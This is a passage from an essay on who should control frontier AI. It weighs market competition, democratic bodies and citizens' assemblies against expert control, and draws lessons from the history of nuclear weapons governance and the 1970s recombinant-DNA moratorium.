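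Frey's remedy is competition policy. He objects to contracts that stop employees from joining or founding rivals, and to large companies quietly buying stakes in promising start-ups. He cites the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who attribute rising concentration in American industry more to lobbying than to the advantages of size. Size may matter more in frontier AI, because training a model can cost billions of dollars.

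Breaking up the leading developers would also add competitors to the race, which usually raises the risk of disaster in the race model described earlier. Bostrom likewise accepts that a developer with competitors close behind has less room for precautions. Rules that let customers move their data and switch easily between models carry less of this risk, because they would help smaller companies compete in applications without adding another developer at the frontier.

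## The case for democratic control

Customers can leave a company whose models they dislike, but a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought anything from it. Markets give these people no vote, and neither would a board of specialists. Supporters of democratic control think people exposed to a grave risk should have a say in whether others may take it. Even Masley, who mostly defends data centres and chatbots against their critics, worries in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that AI could impose enormous risks that citizens never agreed to and would stop if they could.

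### Consent and authority

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone political authority. By authority he means the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without her consent.

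Governments can't base their right to rule on actual consent, since most people have never given it. Requiring everybody's consent would also let any one person block a useful system. Estlund asks instead whether a way of deciding would be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken ones do. Suppose one religion is true. Its followers know something important that other people don't, but because the others can reasonably doubt it, this knowledge doesn't entitle the followers to rule them. Estlund rejects rule by political experts for the same reason, even if such experts exist.

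A coin toss would pass this test of fairness, because it favours nobody. Estlund thinks people would refuse to let coin tosses make their laws, since they expect a procedure to use some intelligence. Democracy therefore has to do better than chance, though it need not do better than the best experts. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convict he believes innocent, because trials tend to reach the right verdict, even if this one didn't. Estlund adds that people would be wrong to refuse consent to such a system if asked, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release them from its authority.

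Jason Brennan can reply with his competence principle. As *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports, he only has to claim that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that knowledge entitles them to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, also finds that Estlund's argument doesn't defeat every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. But another objection to such rule doesn't depend on what everyone could accept. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't bring back much the same problem. Someone who can't tell whether a model is dangerous may be equally unable to tell which of two evaluators to obey when they disagree.

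Estlund's argument is about commands, so it applies more directly to an expert body with binding powers than to a company. A company that trains a dangerous model exposes people to harm but doesn't order them to do anything. Estlund does think that a person's refusal of interference with their body or property counts even when the refusal is wrong. Yet drivers and factories also endanger strangers without asking each of them, and the law determines which of these risks are acceptable. The argument from consent is best read as a case for a public decision about large risks. It doesn't favour many centres of control over one, since a national law binds everybody too.

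### Laws, committees, shares and lotteries

Legislation is the most familiar form of democratic control. A parliament can set conditions for training or releasing a model, create an agency to enforce them and appoint a committee to question the agency. The Irish parliament's joint committee on AI made 85 recommendations in its first report, published on 16 December 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. The committee asked to become permanent and called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Such a committee can expose a bad decision but can't reverse it unless the law gives it that power.

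Public ownership could also give citizens a vote in how AI companies are run. Senator Sanders's proposed fund, for example, would vote its shares in those companies. But if officials cast the votes, citizens would have only indirect control, and a government that appointed the officials could use the shares for its own purposes.

A minipublic is a small group of citizens, chosen by lot, who study a question and give a judgement. Robert Dahl proposed one in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989; quoted in Spada and Peixoto, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, 2025). About a thousand citizens would consider a single issue, perhaps for a year, and then announce their choices. A separate panel could choose the issues. The citizens could hold hearings and commission research, and a committee of specialists would advise them but have no vote.

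Today's panels are usually smaller. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes groups of 30 to 200 people. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, adjusted so that the group matches the population in age, gender and income. A full citizens' assembly has about 100 members, who deliberate for about 20 days.

### What citizens' panels on AI have done

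In an early exercise in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The project, called Collective Constitutional AI, showed that developers could turn public votes into training instructions, but Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

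In 2024, fraudsters in Taiwan were using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) to sell bogus investments. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes how the digital ministry recruited 447 citizens through a text-message lottery to discuss online what platforms should do. Many initially wanted to make platforms disclose how their algorithms work, but support for this fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, a new anti-fraud law made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose deepfakes.

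This is the clearest case of a panel on AI affecting a decision, and it probably helped that the ministry that convened it could also propose a law. Few people defend investment fraud, though, so it was an easier test than delaying a popular model would be. Stanger also repeats a claim by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, that trust in the government rose from about 9 per cent in 2014 to over 70 per cent in 2020. Tang helped design the policies in question, and other events in Taiwan during those years may also have affected trust.

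*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers. Over four days the members wrote 20 non-binding proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for works made by people and long-term funding for research.

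The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery corrected the difference in education and reduced the political one, but weighting cannot recover the views of the 6,266 people who did not reply.

The European Commission, which can propose laws, has also used a citizens' panel. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states met three times and made 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, which covered AI among other topics. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, but this does not commit it to adopting any of them.

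Small panels can also misjudge what the public wants. Spada and Peixoto found that the median minipublic in an OECD database had 40 members. If 60 per cent of the population supports a policy, a random group of 40 will lack a majority for it about 13 per cent of the time, while a group of 1,000 will almost never do so. Members also influence one another, so their opinions aren't independent. Spada and Peixoto would rather justify such panels by their power to include neglected groups or stop organised minorities from dominating. On that view, a panel on AI would act as a check on lobbyists rather than speak for the whole nation.

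Whoever selects the speakers for a citizens' assembly also has power. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes an organiser of Irish citizens' juries who found that jurors tended to follow the experts when the experts agreed. At one event, all the experts wanted to keep Ireland's electoral system, and he thought this led the jurors to debate its flaws too little. A panel that heard only from AI company staff could likewise repeat their shared mistakes.

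### A federation of libraries

Stanger proposes a more permanent arrangement in the same essay, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in September 2026. It has four parts:

- **Tiers.** People would have to prove who and where they are to use the most dangerous capabilities, while everything else stayed open.
- **Privacy.** Operators would prove what their machines were running without being able to read what users did on them.
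- **Federation.** Local institutions would run small AI systems and connect them through open standards.
- **Portability.** Users could take their history with a system to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

Stanger calls her local systems Kami, after small spirits in Japanese folklore that each belong to one place. A historical society might keep one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and cites the box that holds each document. Its charter would limit its computing power and expire after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. This comes close to public ownership with a vote, but the system is small and only the board would vote. Stanger wants libraries and similar bodies, rather than universities, to run the federation because universities depend on AI companies for computing power. She estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions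 would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each.

She prefers this to the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026. She argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Facebook funded an Oversight Board with more than $200 million, and in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. The comparison is inexact because Hassabis's body would test models from many companies and could eventually block a model that failed its tests from the US market.

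The federation would give communities power over how they use AI, but little over what the leading companies train. A library's Kami could follow its charter while a company elsewhere built a system that nobody could control. The tiers would also need a common standard for which capabilities are dangerous, and some central body would have to set it. Taiwan's experience doesn't show how a federation would solve these problems, since its panel advised a national ministry and the result was a national law.

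### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI creates no special need for legitimacy that participation would meet, and that participation overlaps with existing institutions. He also argues that participation leads to injustice because it takes resources, that it has moral blind spots, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

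The Swiss case illustrates the objection about resources. Few people can give up two weekends, and those who can't may have the most to lose. The objection about overlap depends on how well existing institutions work. Stanger reports that the US government won't publish its framework for reviewing models, and citizens can hardly rely on an institution whose rules they can't read. Himmelreich's own proposal to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic would help. An agency could do this by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for its decisions and hearing appeals.

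Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratization may have drawbacks. Much of this dispute is about direct participation. Someone could agree with Himmelreich about citizens' panels and still want a legislature to license the largest training runs.

### Speed, secrecy and borders

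Legislatures are slow, and so are the panels meant to help them. Ireland's committee had to repeat its request for a citizens' assembly in June 2026, through its vice-chair, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since open models are only months behind closed ones, a panel that took Dahl's full year might report after anyone could download the capability it was discussing. A permanent panel would at least avoid the set-up delay. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for one in Britain.

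Secrecy is a bigger problem for panels of citizens chosen by lot than for elected committees. A committee can hear classified evidence in closed session. Panel members would need security clearance, and removing those who failed the checks would make the selection less random. But neither group needs to know how a cyberattack works to decide how much risk of one is acceptable.

National electorates also leave out most of the people at risk, since American voters alone choose the government with the most power over the leading companies. Dahl's point that rulers neglect people without a vote applies to foreigners too. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make worldwide citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. A global panel could tell the US government what people elsewhere think, but it couldn't make the government act on their views.

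### What the public knows, and what it may decide

In the Swiss survey, 53 per cent of respondents said they were not very familiar, or not at all familiar, with AI. Estlund warns against inferring from poor quiz scores that voters can't decide well, because parents also do badly on questions about raising children. The analogy is weaker for AI, since parents see the results of their choices every day, while voters never see most AI models fail. In Taiwan, discussion changed many opinions, which suggests that citizens can learn, but also that a quick referendum might have produced a different rule.

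Majorities may also use their power against people who put nobody at risk. Masley imagines a mostly Catholic town that votes on every new building and so never allows a mosque. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and he thinks it would be wrong for a majority that dislikes chatbots to take them away. This danger is a good reason to limit what majorities may decide about private uses of AI. It is a much weaker reason to deny them a vote on whether a company may risk a disaster, because that risk falls on everyone.

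Voters may not want to settle technical questions themselves. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, and that respondents to one survey trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits. Relying on experts is compatible with Estlund's argument if voters appoint them and can dismiss them, because their authority then comes from the voters rather than from their expertise.

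The usual way to combine democratic control with expertise is for elected bodies to set the goals and specialists to choose the means. A parliament might decide that AI must not help anyone make a biological weapon, and specialists would decide how to test for this. This division works best when the goal is precise and people can check whether the means achieved it.

It breaks down when a technical judgement contains a choice of values. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do harm H, that blocking a safe one would cost B, and that p is the chance that the model is dangerous. An evaluator who wants to keep the expected loss low should block the model when

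pH > (1 − p)B, which means p > B/(B + H)

The evaluator should block at any risk above 10 per cent if H is 9 times B, and at any risk above 1 per cent if H is 99 times B. Two evaluators who agree that the risk is 5 per cent could therefore make opposite decisions, and each could truthfully claim to be carrying out a law against dangerous models. Parliament could fix the ratio itself, but it would have to foresee each kind of harm and decide how much weight to give it. An essay from Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, urges the public to resist companies' attempts to present such choices as purely technical.

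People also often learn what they want only by seeing what it would involve. The Taiwanese citizens wanted algorithmic transparency until they considered what it would require. If they had set that goal on the first day and left the rest to specialists, they would have got a rule that many of them turned out not to want. The specialists would therefore need to report the drawbacks of each option and return to the elected body when those drawbacks changed. If the test itself is secret, they can't do this publicly, and voters depend on representatives who have seen the evidence but can't explain it to them.

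## What the control of nuclear weapons shows

People who want central control of frontier AI cite nuclear weapons more than any other case. The US-China Commission asked for a new Manhattan Project, and Belfield asked for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments kept nuclear weapons under central command, and American voters knew nothing about the atomic bomb until their government had dropped one on Hiroshima. The influence of specialists was much less steady, and they often disagreed on the largest decisions.

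Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1943 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They caution that this is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They therefore focus more on how people made decisions than on how things turned out.

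### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the wartime Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, an engineer. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project to a large construction company that bought land, hired subcontractors and built housing, and puts its spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Another common estimate is $1.9 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes almost $1.2 billion to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers enriched uranium. In 1996 prices, the project's first four bombs cost an average of about $5 billion each, and their total cost was about a third of what the country spent on tanks during the war.

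At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, according to Nuclear Secrecy (2013), a history blog. Because of turnover, more than 500,000 people worked on it over five years, according to the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*. Few of them knew what they were making, because Groves let people learn only what their own task required.

The secrecy rules made spying harder, but they also gave Groves great power over policy. He began by building factories and went on to supervise weapon design, intelligence and the planning of the bombing missions. Zaidi and Dafoe say he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents hadn't seen the secret evidence. In late 1944 and early 1945, the rules stifled three people who thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly soon: the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, and the physicist Leo Szilard.

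Secrecy also kept the armed forces from knowing basic facts about the atomic bomb, even though one authority was in charge of it. In January 1946, military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

### Whether to use the bomb

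In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee with Truman's approval to advise on the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton sat on it with government officials, and none of the members held elected office. Executives from companies such as DuPont and Westinghouse advised the committee, as did a scientific panel made up of Compton's brother Arthur, also a physicist, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi.

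Some of the project's scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area first. The panel disagreed, writing on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1945). According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's document service, the Interim Committee agreed five days later and recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

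In July, Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Groves held up the petition, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombings. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* estimates that the two bombs probably killed more than 100,000 people.

The official scientific advice favoured using the bomb, so politicians did not simply overrule the scientists. But the government ignored another part of that advice: Compton and colleagues wanted Truman to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it and ask how they might cooperate. The Interim Committee reduced this to a mention at the Potsdam conference, where Truman avoided telling the Soviet leaders clearly about the bomb.

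The two groups of scientists understood the physics equally well. They differed over whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, and over how to weigh American lives against the chance of outlawing the weapon later. Oppenheimer's panel admitted it had "no claim to special competence" on the political, social and military problems, an admission close to Dahl's objection to guardianship. If scientists had made the decision, the result would have depended on whether the government appointed Franck's group or Oppenheimer's.

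### An international body of specialists

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own every uranium mine and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still build power stations, but the authority would supply the fuel and inspect the stations. This plan is the closest historical counterpart to the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would also have reserved the dangerous work for one international body.

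The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating. They proposed that the authority do its own research, so that its staff would know enough to recognise new dangers. It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

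The plan also depended on a technical mistake. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, a variant of the same element, that would make it useless for bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most of the others working on the plan knew little about atomic energy and had to learn it from him. They were therefore poorly placed to catch the error. The report conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Groves and several scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report became public, and it has never worked as Oppenheimer hoped.

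Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch made the plan harsher by demanding swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also left most mining to private companies, and he wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable. On 14 June he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in an article for the Carnegie Endowment.

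Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December, ten delegations voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials thought they could stay ahead for decades. Inspection was another obstacle, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to bomb Soviet factories. Inspections of AI projects could create the same problem if they revealed where a country's data centres were vulnerable.

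*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from this failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. That is only part of the explanation, because the Soviet government also had good reason to think Baruch's terms favoured the United States. Supporters of an international AI project can still take some comfort from the episode, because a proposal that would normally have seemed utopian became official American policy less than a year after Hiroshima.

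### A civilian commission

During these negotiations, Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy at home. An early bill would have given the armed forces a large role. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the project's other scientists opposed it and lobbied for civilian control, which they largely won. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's bomb-making materials and most of the plants that produced them.

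The scientists succeeded by writing articles, giving interviews and visiting members of Congress. They had more influence as campaigners in a public debate than they later had as secret advisers. But the campaign left them less time to examine the plans for international control.

The act made data about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it and ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain had already restarted its own programme, but the act gave it another reason to continue.

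### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists, notably Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, the "Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a heavy form of hydrogen, and adding more of this cheap fuel would increase the size of the explosion almost without limit. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman apparently first heard of the idea that October, when a powerful senator was already pressing him for a crash programme.

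The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), about the hydrogen bomb, and none of the eight who attended the meeting endorsed a high-priority programme to develop it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the country should never build it, because its only purpose was to devastate vast areas and it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted American restraint to depend on a similar Soviet promise. In the same report, the advisers recommended looking into faster production of bomb material and making more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

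They rejected the hydrogen bomb even though they thought it had a better than even chance of working within five years. They argued that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb.

In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, three of the five commissioners opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. The other two wanted to hold secret talks with the Soviet Union first and develop the bomb if those failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, feared that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, replied that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed. He also admitted his "lack of special competence" in such questions.

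The commissioners normally decided themselves which new weapons to develop, after consulting the Defense Department. They passed this decision to the president because they thought its consequences went far beyond their responsibilities. So a body with delegated powers voluntarily returned its most important decision to an elected politician.

Truman appointed three officials to advise him. Lilienthal, by then the commission's chairman, opposed the bomb, the defence secretary supported it, and Acheson, now secretary of state, was undecided. The defence secretary sent the military chiefs' recommendation to Truman without going through the other two. Truman had already made up his mind when the three met him on 31 January 1950, and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press's blog.

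The president told the public that day that he had directed the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). He also ordered a review of the country's aims in peace and war. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* records that the officials who recommended this review had asked whether even a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, according to The New York Review of Books, before the review reached him in April.

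The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955, after testing a less powerful design in 1953. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) judges that the advisers were "basically correct". They were probably right that the United States could have waited safely, because it had more than 100 atomic bombs by 1949 and was building many more. It is doubtful that American restraint would have led the Soviet Union to hold back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

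In 1954 officials cross-examined Oppenheimer about this advice at a hearing on his loyalty, and Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reproduces the exchange. The commission then withdrew his security clearance. His past links with communists were the main issue, but the charges also covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Other advisers could see that unwelcome advice might later count against them.

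### Promoter and regulator

The commission built nuclear weapons and was also responsible for protecting people from them. Another conflict arose in 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The commission then had to both encourage the industry and decide whether its reactors were safe. Critics argued that it neglected safety to promote the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and weapons to another agency.

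The commission's expertise was also lopsided. A physicist who could predict an explosion's size did not necessarily know what its fallout would do to a child's thyroid. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, an official history, that the physical sciences dominated the commission's research division and its main advisory committee, while the life sciences had played only a supporting role during the war. The commission had no director of biology and medicine until October 1947.

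Secrecy hid some of the resulting harm. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and later the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most without their informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret if they might cause lawsuits or damage public opinion. The order was meant to avoid embarrassment, since the documents would not have helped anyone build a bomb.

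In 1954 the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers, who were among the world's best specialists, had predicted. Fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one crew member died. During the same decade the Atomic Energy Commission assured people living near its Nevada test site that fallout posed no danger to them. In 1990 Congress voted to compensate some of those who had later developed cancer.

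### Who may order an attack

In July 1945, Truman's government authorised commanders to drop further bombs on Japan as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission. American policy has left the decision to the president ever since, and the law does not require anyone else to agree.

This rule reduces the unilateralist's curse among generals, because an officer who misjudges a crisis may not start a nuclear war alone. It offers little protection against a president's mistake. The rule was also less strict in practice. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly let some senior commanders use nuclear weapons in emergencies if they couldn't reach him. From the 1960s the government fitted many weapons with electronic locks that opened only with a code, so the rule no longer depended on obedience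 alone.

The next table sets out who made each decision, what the specialists advised and what followed.

| Decision | Who decided | What specialists advised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Using the bomb (1945)** | Truman | The official panel favoured military use; Franck's group wanted a demonstration first | The United States bombed two cities |
| **International control (1946)** | Truman, Baruch and Stalin | An international authority should own all dangerous activities | No agreement, then an arms race |
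| **Control at home (1946)** | Congress | Most project scientists wanted civilian control; several leaders accepted a military role | A civilian commission with strict secrecy |
| **Hydrogen bomb (1950)** | Truman | The official advisers opposed it; Teller and others favoured it | American test in 1952, Soviet equivalent in 1955 |
| **Nuclear power (1954–1974)** | The commission, under Congress | Commission staff judged the safety of an industry it promoted | Congress split the commission |
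| **Ordering an attack (since 1945)** | The president | The president need not ask them | No nuclear attack since Nagasaki |

Every decision in the table was made centrally, at least within the United States, and no independent body of specialists had the final say in any of them. The history therefore provides more evidence about central command than about guardianship.

### How long the monopoly lasted

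The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. In September 1944 Bush and Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945 Groves usually said it would take the Soviet Union twenty years. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 to control 97 per cent of world output. He could not easily discuss this reasoning in public, so few people could point out that the Soviet Union might find uranium of its own.

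Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone, but the public made a better forecast of how long the United States could keep the secret of the atomic bomb. In a September 1945 poll, 90 per cent of Americans thought that the country couldn't keep it for long. The public was less accurate by October 1947, when about 60 per cent believed that the Soviet Union was already producing atomic bombs in quantity. The first Soviet test was still two years away.

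The monopoly would have ended without spies, but they shortened it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the project with the British team, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The American government also helped by publishing the Smyth Report a few days after Hiroshima. The report was an account of the project by Henry Smyth, who later sat on the commission, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had supported its publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limits of what people could say in public. He wrongly thought it would be of little use to the Soviets.

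The Manhattan Project had military guards, isolated sites and compartmentalized work, yet a few well-placed people still leaked its main design. That is a reason to doubt that a government AI project could keep its secrets for decades. But even one or two years of secrecy might be enough for someone who, like Aschenbrenner, wants a short lead for safety work.

Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States at least to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman did not attack because the public was tired of war, his planners didn't know where the Soviet facilities were, and the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Overconfidence probably held officials back too, since those who expected a long American monopoly saw no urgent need to act. The monopoly also brought few diplomatic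 gains. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not make Soviet negotiators more flexible.

### How far the bomb spread

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed it) and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and several other countries abandoned their programmes before building one.

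The international arrangements that helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons were weaker than those Oppenheimer or Baruch wanted. The UN's atomic energy commission dissolved in 1952, and the IAEA, which began work in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own the world's uranium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most countries promised not to acquire the bomb in return for help with nuclear power, while the five that already had it promised to pursue disarmament. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay on lessons for AI, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

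The evidence fits this suggestion, though inspections only partly explain why few countries have nuclear weapons. Bomb material is also difficult and expensive to make, and many countries that could have made it relied on American protection instead. An agency that only inspected AI projects would have a harder task if training a dangerous model became cheap.

### Two readings of the record

Defenders of central control can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that nobody has set one off without authorization, and that only nine countries have any. These major achievements are partly due to presidential control, locks on the weapons and guarded stores of nuclear material, none of which a market would have supplied.

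Luck may also have played a large part. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a disaster. The government did not release his assessment until 2013.

A long record without nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 would have been

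0.99^81 ≈ 0.44

The record is compatible with a risk that most people would consider far too high. It does count against a risk as large as 3 per cent a year, which would have given only about an 8 per cent chance of such a record.

Critics argue that central control let politicians overrule their specialists and let agencies escape scrutiny. The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb supports the first complaint, but the decision to bomb Japan mostly doesn't. Elected leaders are also entitled to overrule specialists, and the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 based much of their case on morality, on which Dahl would deny that they had any special authority.

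The complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the plutonium injections and the failed forecasts both lasted longer than they would have in the open. A state must keep bomb designs secret, as defenders can point out, but the government didn't need to hide the injuries or the arguments about policy. The 1949 advisers asked it to declassify enough for a public statement about the hydrogen bomb, but it kept most of their report secret until 1974. For more than 24 years, voters therefore could not compare Truman's decision with the advice he had rejected.

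## What other technologies show

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and never gave up control of them, so the history of nuclear weapons can't show how scientists or local citizens would manage a dangerous technology. Both groups tried to manage recombinant DNA in the 1970s. In the same decade, the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons, and the US government was losing its near-monopoly on cryptography.

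### Scientists write their own rules

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg gave up that experiment a few months later.

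Splicing DNA soon became much easier. In July 1974, Berg and a few colleagues responded with a request, which had no legal force, that scientists everywhere put off two kinds of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

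The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California. Berg chose whom to invite. The organisers admitted 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the last morning the scientists voted to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five opposed the final statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and called for using strains of bacteria and viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

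This is good evidence that specialists can act for the common good. The scientists noticed a possible danger before politicians did, and they delayed their own research because of it. But they knew less about some of the risks than their reputations suggested. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. The scientists also had an interest in keeping control. The evening before the vote, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to stick together.

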